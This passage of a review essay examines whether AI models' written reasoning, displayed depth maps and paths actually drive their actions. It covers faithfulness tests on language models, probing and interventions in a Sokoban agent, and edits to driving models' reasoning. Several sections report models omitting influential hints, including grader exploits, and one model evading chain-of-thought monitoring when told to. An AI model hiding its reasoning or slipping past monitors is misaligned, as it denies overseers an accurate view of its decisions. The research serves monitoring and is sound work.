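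The result therefore depends on which states count as readable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest deciding this either by testing whether people can answer questions about the model's reasoning from the state alone or by looking at what training optimised the state to do. Ordinary chain-of-thought does well on the second criterion because models learn it by imitating human writing, although heavy training for correct answers could weaken this advantage.

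They consider only states that translate into text, but the same test suits geometry. A person could use a decoded depth map to answer questions about distance, so it might break up a long silent computation about space, but it would help much less with questions about reasons. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe a similar problem with models that write a whole text at once and then revise it. If "The answer is 8" becomes "The answer is 7" in the next draft, a reader can tell that the model changed its answer but not why. Similarly, a user who sees a robot redraw its path from one bowl to the other can't tell why it did so. Chain-of-thought has an advantage here because it imitates people's explanations as well as their conclusions.

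Complexity theory offers some support for the idea that planning in particular needs depth. Under widely believed conjectures, shallow circuits can't solve the general problem of planning in a Markov decision process, a standard mathematical model of step-by-step decisions with uncertain outcomes. That result is about how difficulty grows with problem size, so it doesn't imply that a model must write anything down before a simple task such as picking up a cup.

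### Does the answer depend on the text?

Experiments are needed to tell whether models use their written reasoning in practice. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) ran some of the first systematic tests in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, mostly with a 175-billion-parameter language model and eight sets of multiple-choice questions.

In a test called early answering, researchers cut the reasoning off after each sentence and made the model answer immediately. If the answer is the same after the first sentence as after the last, the later sentences probably didn't determine it. On three sets of fairly easy science questions, the reasoning changed the answer less than 10% of the time. On AQuA, a set of algebra problems, it changed the answer more than 60% of the time.

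They also had another model rewrite one sentence of the reasoning to contain an error, and the original model continued from there. In one question, 30% of a population owned a television and 24% of those owners had at least four, which is 7.2% of the population. When the 24% was changed to 20% in the reasoning, the model calculated 6% and chose 4.67% from the available options, even though the question still contained the correct 24%. Across the eight sets, inserted mistakes mattered most on the algebra problems and least on the easy science questions.

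Reasoning also helped most on the algebra problems, where it raised accuracy from 28% to 43%. On the easiest science questions, accuracy was 96% with or without reasoning. But a model's answers can depend on reasoning that barely improves accuracy. On LogiQA, a set of logic questions, reasoning raised accuracy by only one percentage point, yet the answers depended on it more than they did on any other set except AQuA.

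Two further tests suggested that the benefit came from the meaning of the text. Replacing the reasoning with rows of dots gave no improvement over answering directly, so the extra processing time alone didn't explain the benefit. Rewording the reasoning made little difference, so the model was probably not encoding hidden information in its choice of words.

Jia and Mu (2026) updated the inserted-mistake test with newer models in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*. They took a model's correct answers, altered one step of the reasoning, deleted everything after it and made the model continue. Gemma-2-9B then followed the error to a wrong answer in 3.9% of cases on GSM8K (school mathematics), 22.3% on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) and 40.9% on BIG-Bench Hard (difficult reasoning problems). Its ordinary accuracy fell across the same three benchmarks, from 86.5% to 74.8% to 57.9%.

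The researchers had altered numbers on GSM8K but verbal claims on the other two sets, which made the comparison flawed. They therefore tried each kind of error on both easy and hard problems. Wrong numbers misled the model in 64.5% of cases on BIG-Bench Hard's multistep arithmetic, while wrong verbal claims misled it in 6.5% on GSM8K. Difficulty mattered far more than the kind of error. A second ordinary model showed the same pattern. In a third model, trained to reason at length, errors spread less often and the pattern was weaker.

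A model that avoids an inserted error may have ignored its written reasoning, or it may have read the error and corrected it. Jia and Mu used another language model to separate these cases, but the share it classified as silently ignoring the error ranged from 4.0% to 89.2% across four versions of its prompt. The rates at which the model followed the error did not depend on this prompt, so they are more reliable.

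Jia and Mu are pessimistic about monitoring because the text gives no information about the answer on easy tasks, and an error on hard tasks spreads before anyone can intervene. The second finding is a problem for anyone trying to stop a mistake in time, but it is encouraging for anyone trying to learn how the model reached its answer, because it shows that the written steps affect the result. But the evidence comes from models with at most nine billion parameters and concerns only the text's effect on the answer. Jia and Mu do not claim that the text describes the computation that produced it.

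### Reasons left out and reasons made up

Another kind of test checks whether a model mentions something known to have influenced its answer. Chen and colleagues ran the best-known version in 2025, and *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes and extends it. Chen's team added six kinds of hints to multiple-choice questions, including an answer the user appeared to favour, an answer hidden in the question's metadata, unethically obtained information and a way to exploit the grader. When a hint had influenced the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Reasoning that left out the hint was longer on average than reasoning that mentioned it, so length does not indicate completeness.

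Young repeated the design with 12 openly available models, 498 questions and 41,832 runs. The models acknowledged influential hints in 39.7% to 89.9% of cases, so the low figures from 2025 do not describe reasoning models in general. A model's family and training predicted its rate better than its size did. The models least often acknowledged hints that appealed to consistency (35.5%) and to the user's opinion (53.9%).

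In a keyword search, about 87.5% of the reasoning texts acknowledged the hint, compared with about 28.6% of the final answers. This favours reading the reasoning over the explanation that a user normally receives. But a keyword search is a crude measure, because a model can mention a hint in order to dismiss it. Even with more careful methods, three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

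Models also credit influences that had no effect. In *A Heart Means Recursion*, Tartaglini, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave models a picture of a coloured shape and a simple programming problem that can be solved by recursion, in which a function calls itself, or by iteration, which uses a loop. The shape was irrelevant to the problem, but the prompt told the model to look at it. GPT-5.4 never chose recursion without a picture, but chose it every time when shown a red heart.

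The researchers tested 288 symbols and compared each one's measured effect with what the models wrote. In 74.7% of reasoning traces where a symbol had no effect, GPT-5.4 still wrote that the symbol determined the choice. It wrote this in only 50.4% of traces where the symbol did have an effect. Gemini 3.1 Pro usually made the opposite error. It dismissed the symbol as irrelevant in 71.5% of traces where the symbol had an effect and in 77.9% where it did not, so its dismissals gave readers almost no help in judging whether a symbol had an effect.

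Some features of the design may exaggerate the problem. GPT-5.4 already chose iteration every time, so a symbol it read as favouring iteration could not have changed the result, and crediting the symbol would count as an error. Telling the model to look at the picture also encourages it to find a use for it. When the researchers added pictures without mentioning them, GPT-5.4 never referred to them in its reasoning, even when they changed its behaviour substantially. For Gemini, the researchers counted any change of at least 10 percentage points as an effect. With 20 samples and a starting rate of 40%, a symbol with no influence would reach that threshold by chance about half the time.

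Even with these reservations, the study gives a reason for caution that the hint tests could not. A reader who finds a clear statement such as "the arrow suggests working from the top down, so I'll use recursion" can't assume that the arrow made any difference. The main advantage of text over geometry is that a model can state reasons, but it can also state reasons that played no part.

### What an incomplete record can still reveal

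Defenders of written reasoning reply that the hint tests are too strict. Zaman and Srivastava argue that many supposedly unfaithful texts are only incomplete. They first reproduced the finding that models often leave out the hint. In three small models, at least 80% of the answers that a hint had changed came with reasoning that did not mention it. They then replaced that reasoning with three dots, which changed more than 20% of the answers in many settings and 60% in one. This suggests that the reasoning often affected the answer even when it left out the hint.

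A hint can also act through text that never mentions it. Suppose a question includes the remark that a professor favours answer B. The model writes an argument for B without mentioning the professor, and the argument then leads it to choose B. Zaman and Srivastava separated a hint's effect through the text from its direct effect, and found that part of the influence passed through the text. In such a case, the reader sees an argument that contributed to the answer, but not the hint that prompted it.

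If models leave hints out only because they have to be brief, then repeated attempts should sometimes include them. Zaman and Srivastava drew many samples for each question and calculated the chance that at least one of k samples mentioned the hint. With 16 samples, the chance for the professor's opinion was close to 90% for one model but below 50% for the other two. For answers hidden in metadata or marked with black squares, more samples hardly helped. Brevity may therefore explain some omissions, but not those of the metadata and black-square hints. Even when more samples help, a person who reads a single trace can still miss the hint.

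The evaluation organisation METR makes a more practical defence in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025). METR asks whether the written reasoning contains enough information for developers to monitor a model, rather than everything that affected its decision. It suggests treating the reasoning as a scratchpad for tasks that require memory or planning. An engineer's rough calculations show how she worked out the load on a bridge, even if they leave out why she chose the project.

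This defence is strongest for tasks too long for the model to do silently, where hiding its intermediate results would make the model less accurate. Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite experiments in which a model could succeed only by reasoning in text, and in which it struggled to hide its intentions from a monitor while still succeeding. The defence is much weaker for a small influence on an easy choice, because a model can follow a professor's opinion, or prefer recursion after seeing a heart, without writing out its reasoning.

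A robot's work probably includes both kinds of task. Deciding in what order to clear a kitchen may take a long series of dependent steps, so written reasoning could be a useful record of it. Moving the hand leaves no such record in MolmoAct2, which produces dozens of actions per second without writing anything. Tests on cars and robots are needed to show whether they follow the reasoning they do write.

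The line between these tasks also moves as models improve. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* (2026) reports tests in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had to answer without written reasoning. The measure is how long a person would need for tasks the model completes half the time. This was about 3 minutes for the earlier GPT-5.5 and probably between 15 and 40 minutes for Astra. The estimate is rough because Astra scored at least 98% on ten of the 37 benchmarks, so the researchers had to add ten imaginary sets of longer tasks and assume Astra would fail them all.

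On a task that requires following a chain of lookups, accuracy without written reasoning rose from 63% for GPT-5.5 to 100% for Astra. On the abstract puzzles of ARC-AGI-2 it rose from 1% to 55%, but on Sudoku only from 25% to 31%. Meaningless filler now helps as well. Placing the numbers from 1 to 500 after a competition mathematics problem raised Astra's accuracy from 77% to about 89%, whereas Lanham and colleagues found no benefit from rows of dots in 2023. A model can apparently use the extra tokens for computation that their content does not show.

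Part of the change may come from the model's design. Kahn reports that Astra uses "recurrent depth", which runs some layers repeatedly before producing a word. Running all the layers r times would multiply the opaque serial depth by roughly r. Davies and Bearman note that OpenAI has not categorically confirmed the design. In response to the reports, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and several colleagues said the company had limited the technique to keep the reasoning legible. Pachocki expects monitoring to become harder anyway, for reasons that don't depend on architecture.

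OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes, and it sometimes succeeded when testers told it to evade monitoring. OpenAI found no sign of hidden messages in the text, and takes this to mean the risk may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning.

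## The case for looking inside the network

A sentence about a cup and a line drawn to the cup are both network outputs. Sceptics argue that an output cannot establish which process produced it, so evidence about how a model plans has to come from the computation inside the network.

Barez and colleagues make this argument about written reasoning, and one of their examples is addition. Researchers traced how the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. Part of the network looked up the approximate sum of a number near 36 and a number near 60, while other parts calculated. But when asked how it had found the answer, the model described the method schools teach, adding the digits and carrying the one.

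They think the mismatch comes partly from how a transformer works. It computes many things in parallel, while a text lists one step after another. It may also reach an answer by several routes at once. To find the square root of 144, a model might both recall that 12 × 12 = 144 and calculate the root, so deleting the written step "144 = 12 × 12" needn't change the answer. Some models also correct their mistakes without saying so. A model may write that the longest side of a triangle is 16 cm and then use the correct figure of 13 cm a few lines later, so anyone who followed the written steps would get a different answer.

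Barez and colleagues therefore call written reasoning causal if changing it changes the answer, and faithful only if it also covers the other computations that mattered. By this standard, the inserted-mistake tests show that some written reasoning is causal, but not whether it is faithful. Barez and colleagues propose finding the internal activity behind each written step, then swapping or removing it to see whether the answer changes. Even Zaman and Srivastava, who defend written reasoning against some of these criticisms, recommend causal tests alongside the hint tests.

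Engineers who rely on a model's written reasoning may fix the wrong thing. Suppose a car's vision system detects a cyclist but classifies the cyclist as a road sign, and the car's written reasoning lists no obstacles ahead. The engineers would look for a fault in detection, when the fault is in classification. Barez and colleagues examined 1,000 recent papers on chain-of-thought and estimated that about a quarter treated it as a way to interpret the model. Among the papers on autonomous systems, 17 of 27 did.

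The same argument applies to geometry, because a depth map can be accurate and a path can match the movement even if the action depends on neither.

### How researchers read and change a network

A network's activations are the numbers that its layers compute on the way to an output. A linear probe is a simple tool for reading them. To build one, researchers run the network on many examples, record the activations g at one place, and label each example with the property that interests them, such as which way an agent later turned. They then fit a list of weights w for each possible label k, which gives that label a score:

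score(k) = w(k) · g

The dot means the probe multiplies each activation by its weight and adds up the results. The probe predicts the label with the highest score. Researchers test the probe on new examples. They keep the probe simple so that it can't do much computation itself, and they often compare it with a second probe that receives the network's raw input. If the second probe does just as well, the network may have added nothing.

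A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information. To find out whether the network uses it, researchers change the activations and watch the behaviour. They can do this in three main ways.

They can add the probe's weights to the activations, which pushes the network towards representing label k. They can also erase the information by removing the part of g that lies along the probe's direction:

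g′ = g − (w · g / w · w) w

Researchers can erase the information a probe uses from the network's activations, so that the probe's score is zero for every example. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) introduced this test of whether behaviour depends on the information. They can also use activation patching, which copies activations from a run on one input into a run on another. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, explains that erasing tests the effect of losing the information, while patching tests whether the information is enough to produce the behaviour.

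If erasing information from a network leaves its behaviour unchanged, the result is hard to interpret. The network may never have used the information, or it may have had another copy. Barez and colleagues describe networks in which a second route takes over when researchers block the first.

### The plan inside a Sokoban agent

The clearest example of this method comes from Sokoban, a puzzle game in which a player pushes boxes onto targets in a small maze. The player can't pull boxes, so one careless push can make a puzzle unsolvable, and playing well requires looking ahead. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a network that had learned the game from rewards alone. The network was given no simulator or search procedure and wasn't trained to display a plan.

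The board has 8 by 8 squares. Each of the network's three layers has a memory with the same layout, which holds 32 numbers for every square, and the network updates this memory three times before each move. Bush and colleagues guessed that a plan would consist of two facts about each square:

- **Agent approach direction:** the direction from which the agent will next step onto the square, or "never".
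- **Box push direction:** the direction in which the agent will next push a box off the square, or "never".

They labelled the squares by letting the agent finish each game and recording what it did. They then fitted probes that received only the 32 numbers for one square. Each probe has 160 weights and no information about the rest of the board, so it can't compute a route. These probes still predicted both facts far better than probes that received the board itself.

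Reading every square this way produces a map of arrows, which usually form connected routes from boxes to targets. Bush and colleagues watched the network extend several routes at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and replace some that turned out to be blocked. When they made the agent wait five moves before acting, the decoded plan became more accurate over the 15 extra updates.

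They then altered the plan. They designed levels in which the agent could reach the boxes by a short or a long route, and it normally took the short one. They added the probe's weights for "never" to the network's memory at the squares of the short route, and the weights for the direction that leads along the long route at that route's first square. The board stayed the same. In a second set of levels, they did the same to a box's route. Each set had 200 levels, made by rotating and reflecting 25 designs. They counted an intervention as a success only if the agent solved the level by the long route.

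| Layer changed | Agent's route, probe weights | Agent's route, random numbers | Box's route, probe weights | Box's route, random numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Random numbers of about the same overall size as the probe's weights diverted the agent in roughly 30% of cases, so simply disturbing the short route sometimes works. The gap between the columns measures the effect of the plan's content. It is large for the agent's route in every layer, but only about 25 percentage points for the box's route in the first layer. In the examples Bush and colleagues show, the arrows decoded after the change also formed a new plan along the long route.

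This is better evidence than a displayed path because Bush and colleagues changed the plan itself. The probes alone would not have been enough. They were fitted to the agent's later moves, so the decoded plan was bound to resemble those moves, just as MolmoAct's path resembles the movement of its gripper. But when the researchers changed the plan and kept the board the same, the agent carried out the new plan over many moves, even though the old one was shorter. MolmoAct's steering test changed the input image instead. Training also never rewarded the Sokoban agent for showing anyone a plan, so the plan can't be an explanation it learned to give.

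In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) explain part of how such a plan forms by examining the connections in a similar Sokoban network. They found that certain parts of the network's memory each represent pushing a box in one direction, and that the connections between these parts encode how each push changes the box's position. This lets the network extend a route square by square. At an obstacle, negative values spread back along the route and erase its last few steps, which leaves room for an alternative. This explains how the network revises a plan, which goes beyond showing that the plan affects behaviour.

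### Giving internal states a physical meaning

The Sokoban plan was fairly easy to find because the network's memory has the same layout as the board. A robot's network stores a scene in latent vectors, or latents, which have no obvious units, so some researchers try to build networks whose latents correspond to physical quantities.

Peper, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Four Principles for Physically Interpretable World Models*, give a definition with two parts. First, there must be a function v that translates a latent z into the physical variables that govern the scene, such as position and speed. Second, the latents must change as physics requires:

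v(dyn(z)) = dyn_phys(v(z))

Here dyn is the model's step from one latent to the next, and dyn_phys is the true physical step. Suppose a ball is 2 metres along a track and moves at 3 metres per second. If we translate the latent into a position and velocity and then apply physics, the ball is at 5 metres one second later. We should also get 5 metres if the model advances its latent by one second and we translate the result. If we get 4 metres, we can read the ball's current state from the latent, but the model's prediction is not physically correct.

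Exact measurements of a scene are often unavailable, so Mao, Umasudhan and Ruchkin (2024), in *Physically Interpretable World Models via Weakly Supervised Representation Learning*, used rough estimates, along with equations of motion whose constants, such as mass or friction, the model had to learn. They tested this approach on a pole-balancing task, a simulated moon landing and a small racing car. The best designs compressed the image with one network and then extracted the physical quantities with another. However, the controller chooses its actions from the camera image, not from the latents, so the latents could satisfy both parts of the definition without explaining the controller's actions.

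A joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) is another kind of world model, in which the latents do determine the action. It predicts the next latent instead of the next image. To plan, it encodes the current image and a goal image, predicts the final latent for each of many possible action sequences, and picks the sequence whose final latent is closest to the goal's. The camera image affects this choice only through the latents.

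Liu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Physically Grounded JEPA World Models for Goal-Conditioned Robotic Planning*, added a training signal called state alignment to such a model. A small extra network G must recover the measured physical state s from two consecutive latents, and training minimises its error:

‖G(z₍t−1₎, z₍t₎) − s₍t₎‖²

State alignment needs two latents because speed cannot be determined from a single moment. The measurements are used only during training. State alignment raised success from 63% to 85% on a task with a jointed arm, from 83% to 98% on pushing a block, from 94% to 100% on navigating between rooms, and from 85% to 87% on moving a cube. *Is Forward Prediction Enough?* (2026) reports that a similar method also improved control of a real robot.

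So physical meaning can make latents more useful as well as more readable. But G is in effect a probe that the researchers trained along with the model. The planner compares whole latents of 192 numbers, and the success rates don't show how much that comparison depends on the physical quantities G can decode. The training signal also applies to latents of real images, so it supports the first part of Peper's definition more directly than the second.

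In *Representation World Model*, Yuan, Zheng and colleagues (2026) make the plan available for inspection in latent space. Their model encodes the current scene and the goal as latents, and the plan is the straight line between them. A second network converts each pair of neighbouring points on the line into an action. This depends on training that shapes the latents so that points along the line correspond to useful actions. Without that part of the training, success at pushing a block fell from 96% to 39%.

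The researchers also fitted probes to latents of real images, then applied them to the points in between, which didn't come from images. The probes recovered the physical state almost as well there, so a person could draw the planned course as a series of positions. By default, though, the model executed only five actions before planning again, and its average success over four tasks was 98%. When it executed 25 actions from one plan, success fell to 69%. The decoded course is therefore a more reliable guide to the next few actions than to the whole task. Yuan and colleagues also didn't change the physical content of a point to see whether the action changed to match, a test Bush and colleagues ran with squares.

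### Which routes carry images and instructions to the action

These world models are small, and their designers shaped the latents deliberately. In a larger vision-language-action model (VLA), researchers can still find out which connections the model's actions depend on. Shi, Ren and colleagues (2026) did this in *VLA-Trace* by blocking attention between chosen groups of tokens while the robot attempted its tasks. Attention is the mechanism through which one token in a transformer takes in information from others. The table gives success rates for two models, π0.5 and OpenVLA, on the four LIBERO suites of simulated tasks.

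| Model | Connection cut | Long | Goal | Spatial | Object |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | None | 93.5% | 96.0% | 98.5% | 99.5% |
| π0.5 | Image to action | 0.0% | 4.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| π0.5 | Text to action | 39.0% | 96.5% | 99.0% | 98.0% |
| π0.5 | Between image and text | 0.0% | 11.5% | 77.0% | 71.5% |
| OpenVLA | None | 58.0% | 74.5% | 75.5% | 74.0% |
| OpenVLA | Image to action | 1.0% | 16.0% | 44.0% | 32.5% |
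| OpenVLA | Text to action | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| OpenVLA | Between image and text | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The two models rely on different connections. π0.5 needs the connection from image to action but can do without the one from text, except on the long tasks. Blocking the image connection around a single critical layer reduced its success on the long tasks to 4%. OpenVLA fails completely without its text connection, and its critical information is spread over more layers. Blocking unimportant connections did little harm in either model. For example, blocking only the words of the instruction lowered π0.5's success rate by an average of 1.3 percentage points. The failures therefore don't simply reflect the disruption of losing a connection.

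π0.5 mixes image and text before it produces an action, so the tokens at the image positions may already carry the instruction by then. In support of this, blocking that mixing reduced success on the ten Goal tasks, which share one scene, to 11.5%, about what we would expect if the robot picked one of the ten at random. The model therefore does not appear to ignore its instructions, and a route that starts at the image can carry more than visual information.

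Shi and colleagues point out that their method tests whether a connection is necessary but not whether it is sufficient. It also doesn't show what passes along the connection, so it can't identify a plan. The method would still suit models that display geometry. Researchers could cut the connection from a depth map to the action, leave the image connected, and see whether the action needs the map.

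### Information that a model has but does not use

The main objection to probes is that they can find information that doesn't affect behaviour. Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) found an example in robots, reported in *Encoded but Not in Control*. They tested four models in simulation, including two that also learn to predict future frames. They kept the scene the same but changed the instruction to name a different object that the robot could see and reach. The robots went for the object in the original instruction in 86.5% to 98.3% of trials, and for the newly named object in at most 13%. Yet in the two models the researchers probed, a linear probe identified the newly named object almost perfectly.

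The perfect score is weak evidence of a plan. The probe received the activations at the instruction's own tokens, and the instruction contained the object's name, so the score is unsurprising and may show only that part of the input is still present.

Probes can also miss information that matters. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) describes networks that count the objects in an image. In the last layer, a probe could read the count from the tokens at the objects, but they didn't affect the answer. In the middle layers, the same tokens did affect the answer, even though the probe could barely read the count from them. So a poor probe score doesn't rule out a hidden plan either.

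Being able to predict a model's future outputs also doesn't show that the model plans them. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) gives the example of a model that outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could probably predict many of its future outputs, but the task requires no planning. The paper therefore counts an internal representation as a plan only if it causes the model to produce the planned word and also shapes the words that lead up to it. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) likewise requires evidence both that the information is present and that the model uses it.

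The Sokoban study meets this standard because its interventions changed what the agent did. The objection is therefore a good reason to distrust probes on their own, but not the whole approach. Even when an intervention works, researchers may not have found the mechanism, because the internal features most closely aligned with the probe direction don't necessarily carry the effect. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) examines whether they do, starting from a probe direction that affects behaviour.

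### Whether the method extends to foundation models

A network trained to play Sokoban is tiny compared with a foundation model and handles only one game with fixed rules. Bush and colleagues also found signs of planning in another kind of network and in a simple version of Pac-Man, but they say it is still unknown whether agents generally learn to plan this way.

There is some evidence from larger models. Lindsey and colleagues studied how a general-purpose language model completes rhyming couplets. They found a representation of the rhyming word before the model had written the line, and when they changed that representation, the model wrote a different line that led naturally to the new word. This plan is short, but it meets the strict definition.

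In *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Buurmeijer, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026) fitted linear probes to four VLAs. The probes recovered the position of the robot's hand with an R² of 0.81 to 1.00, where 1 is a perfect prediction and 0 is no better than guessing the average. This result is less impressive because some of these models receive the robot's measured position as input. The probes were noticeably worse at recovering the robot's next action, which is closer to a plan.

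The researchers then changed the activations of π0.5 by the smallest amount that would move the probe's reading into a chosen range. In one test, a real robot had to pick up a mug full of coffee. Without the intervention, it grasped the handle in 14% of trials and otherwise took the rim, which put a gripper finger in the coffee. The intervention raised the rate of handle grasps to 74%, while prompting the robot in words raised it to 46%. In another test, the robot had to choose whether to put a banana or a metal fork in a blender. It chose the banana in 52% of trials without the intervention and in all 50 trials with it.

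So linear interventions can control real choices in a robot foundation model. But an intervention can change a model's choice without showing that the model normally chooses that way. Choosing a handle over a rim is also much simpler than the sequences of moves that Bush and colleagues altered. Barez and colleagues acknowledge that tools for examining a network's internals can need a lot of computing power, may not scale to larger models, and produce results that even experts find hard to interpret.

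The choice of labels may be the hardest part to carry over. In Sokoban, the researchers could write down in advance what a plan should contain for each square and check it against the rest of the game. It is much less clear which concepts make up a robot's plan for clearing a kitchen, and a probe can find only the concepts its designers thought to label.

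## Does a car or robot do what its written reasoning says?

Some cars and robots now write a sentence or more of reasoning before they move, which makes them a useful comparison for machines that display depth maps and paths. Most of the tests on language models checked whether an answer changed. But a car outputs a path, which can shift by a centimetre or by a whole lane, so researchers have to measure the size of the change.

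The usual measure is average displacement error (ADE). A driving model outputs its path as waypoints, the positions the car should reach at T evenly spaced moments. For two paths a and b,

ADE(a, b) = (1/T) Σ ‖a(t) − b(t)‖

where the sum runs over the T moments and ‖a(t) − b(t)‖ is the distance between the two waypoints for moment t. If the distances at three moments are 0, 1 and 2 metres, the ADE is 1 metre. A related measure, final displacement error, counts only the last distance, here 2 metres.

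Developers normally compare a model's path with the one a human driver took, so a lower ADE means a more accurate model. Researchers who study faithfulness often compare two paths from the same model, before and after they change something. A higher ADE then means only that the change had a larger effect.

In some driving models, the path does not depend on the written reasoning. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a survey of reasoning in driving models, describes systems that produce the text and the path separately, both from the same visual features. A practical reason for this design is that writing out the reasoning first takes too long for real-time driving.

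### Editing the text while the road stays the same

Manalu and colleagues at KAIST, a South Korean university, tested four models in which the reasoning can affect the path. AutoVLA writes several steps of reasoning and then outputs the path as further tokens in the same sequence. Nvidia's Alpamayo-R1 and Alpamayo-1.5 each write one sentence that gives a manoeuvre and its cause. A second network generates the path from the main network's internal activity. The two Alpamayo models share an architecture, but only Alpamayo-1.5 was also trained with reinforcement learning. ORION answers a series of questions about the scene and passes its planner an internal vector instead of the text of its answers.

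For each scene, the researchers took the reasoning the model had written, edited it, and had the model generate a new path. The images, the record of the car's recent motion and the random seed stayed the same. They made five kinds of edit:

| Edit | What the researchers did | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Delete | Removed the text | Nothing remains |
| Filler | Replaced the text with meaningless tokens of the same length | Rows of dots |
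| Swap | Inserted the decision from another scene | Slowing for speed bumps becomes accelerating to keep up with the car ahead |
| Mistake | Had a language model rewrite the decision | A nudge to the left becomes a nudge to the right |
| Negate | Reversed the decision with a fixed template | Stopping for a pedestrian becomes driving on because the way is clear |

Deletion and filler test whether the model needs any text at all. The other three edits test whether the meaning of the text matters.

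A path may also shift simply because the words are different. To allow for this, the researchers had a language model reword each text without changing its meaning, and they subtracted the effect of the rewording:

effect = ADE(path after edit, original path) − ADE(path after paraphrase, original path)

Half a metre might be a lot for one model and little for another, so they also measured how far each model's path moved when they blanked its camera images. The table gives the effect of each edit as a percentage of this camera effect. DriveLM contains 799 recorded driving scenes, and PhysicalAI-AV contains 349.

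| Model and scenes | Delete | Filler | Swap | Mistake | Negate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 19.0% | 16.6% | 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.7% |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 25.9% | 17.1% | 4.3% | 10.1% | 1.4% |
| ORION, DriveLM | 7.4% | 8.0% | 0.9% | −0.7% | 4.4% |
| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 6.8% | 0.8% | 2.2% | 14.9% | 3.1% |
| Alpamayo-1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.2% | 3.0% | 14.5% | 19.5% | 18.3% |

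The paths AutoVLA and ORION produce depend more on whether text is present than on what it means. Deleting AutoVLA's reasoning moved its path much further than inserting a decision from another scene did. When a language model rewrote ORION's decision, the path moved no further than it did after a harmless paraphrase.

Alpamayo-1.5 shows the opposite pattern. Deleting its sentence barely changed the path, but all three changes to the sentence's meaning moved it. The largest shift was 0.64 metres, or 19.46% of the 3.28-metre camera effect. Cox and colleagues found something similar in language models, where misleading text could change an answer that the model had formed before it wrote anything.

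This doesn't show that the text accounts for a fifth of the car's decision, because blanking the cameras removes the road, the traffic and the signals all at once, while an edited sentence usually changes one manoeuvre. Following the new sentence may also require only a small movement. Nudging right within a lane instead of left changes the path by perhaps a metre, so an average shift of 0.64 metres could be close to what the edited text called for. ADE also ignores direction, so it can't show whether the car moved the way the new text prescribed. It would be more informative to compare the shift with how far the path should have moved if the car had followed the edited text. The edits may also be unnatural, since a sentence about speed bumps on a smooth road is unlike anything the model would write.

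### Erasing the object that the model gave as its reason

Manalu and colleagues also changed the scene and let AutoVLA and the two Alpamayo models write new reasoning. For example, if a model had written that it was steering around a truck, they erased the truck from every camera image. They used an image editor that also removes shadows and reflections, and discarded cases where a clue remained, such as the red glow of an erased car's tail lights. They prepared edits for 425 objects across the three models.

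In their new reasoning, the models never treated the erased object as still present. This is encouraging because it means they base their stated reasons on the images and don't just repeat typical ones.

The path did not always change to match the written reasoning. In one scene, Alpamayo-1.5 wrote that it would nudge right because of a stopped truck. When the truck was erased, it wrote that it would nudge left because of a vehicle entering from the right, but its path stayed roughly the same. The researchers illustrate this failure but do not report how often it happened.

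### A text can match the path without controlling it

In a simpler test without edits, Manalu and colleagues took the scenes in which a model wrote that it would move left or right and checked whether its path ended on that side.

| Model and scenes | Path ended on the stated side | Share |
|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 187 of 202 | 92.6% |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 66 of 74 | 89.2% |
| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 59 of 121 | 48.8% |
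| Alpamayo-1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 71 of 155 | 45.8% |

AutoVLA's path almost always matched what it had written, but changing the meaning of the text had little effect on the path. We would expect this if the text and the path have a common cause, as the displayed target and the hand do in the toy policy with a small w.

Alpamayo-1.5 responded most consistently to edited content, yet its stated direction predicted its path no better than chance. The median endpoint of paths with "left" in the written reasoning was only 1 centimetre from that of paths with "right". It seems odd that a model would respond to the meaning of its text but not to the direction given there.

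Road curvature could explain much of this. The researchers determined the side from the last waypoint, measured relative to the car's starting position and heading, and they mention no correction for the shape of the road. An Alpamayo-1.5 path covers 6.4 seconds. At 15 metres per second, the car travels 96 metres in that time. On a gentle left-hand bend with a radius of 500 metres, a car that simply stays in its lane ends up about

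96² / (2 × 500) ≈ 9.2 metres

to the left of its original heading. If the model writes that it will nudge right, and the car does move half a metre to the right within its lane, it still ends up 8.7 metres to the left. The test would count this as a contradiction.

Foutter and colleagues guard against this error by warning their automatic annotator that a path on a curved road moves sideways even when the car keeps to its lane. Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026) found in *Drive the Thoughts* that automatic judges detected mismatches between text and path better when given the car's position relative to its lane. The F1 scores of four judges ranged from 0.56 to 0.62 with raw waypoints and from 0.65 to 0.82 with lane information.

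Curvature may not explain everything, because AutoVLA scored 89.2% on scenes from the same dataset. But the two models committed to a direction in different sets of scenes and may have described different manoeuvres. On DriveLM, AutoVLA's "left" and "right" paths were 7 metres apart at the median endpoint, which suggests that many were full turns. A bend in the road is much less likely to hide a turn at a junction than a nudge.

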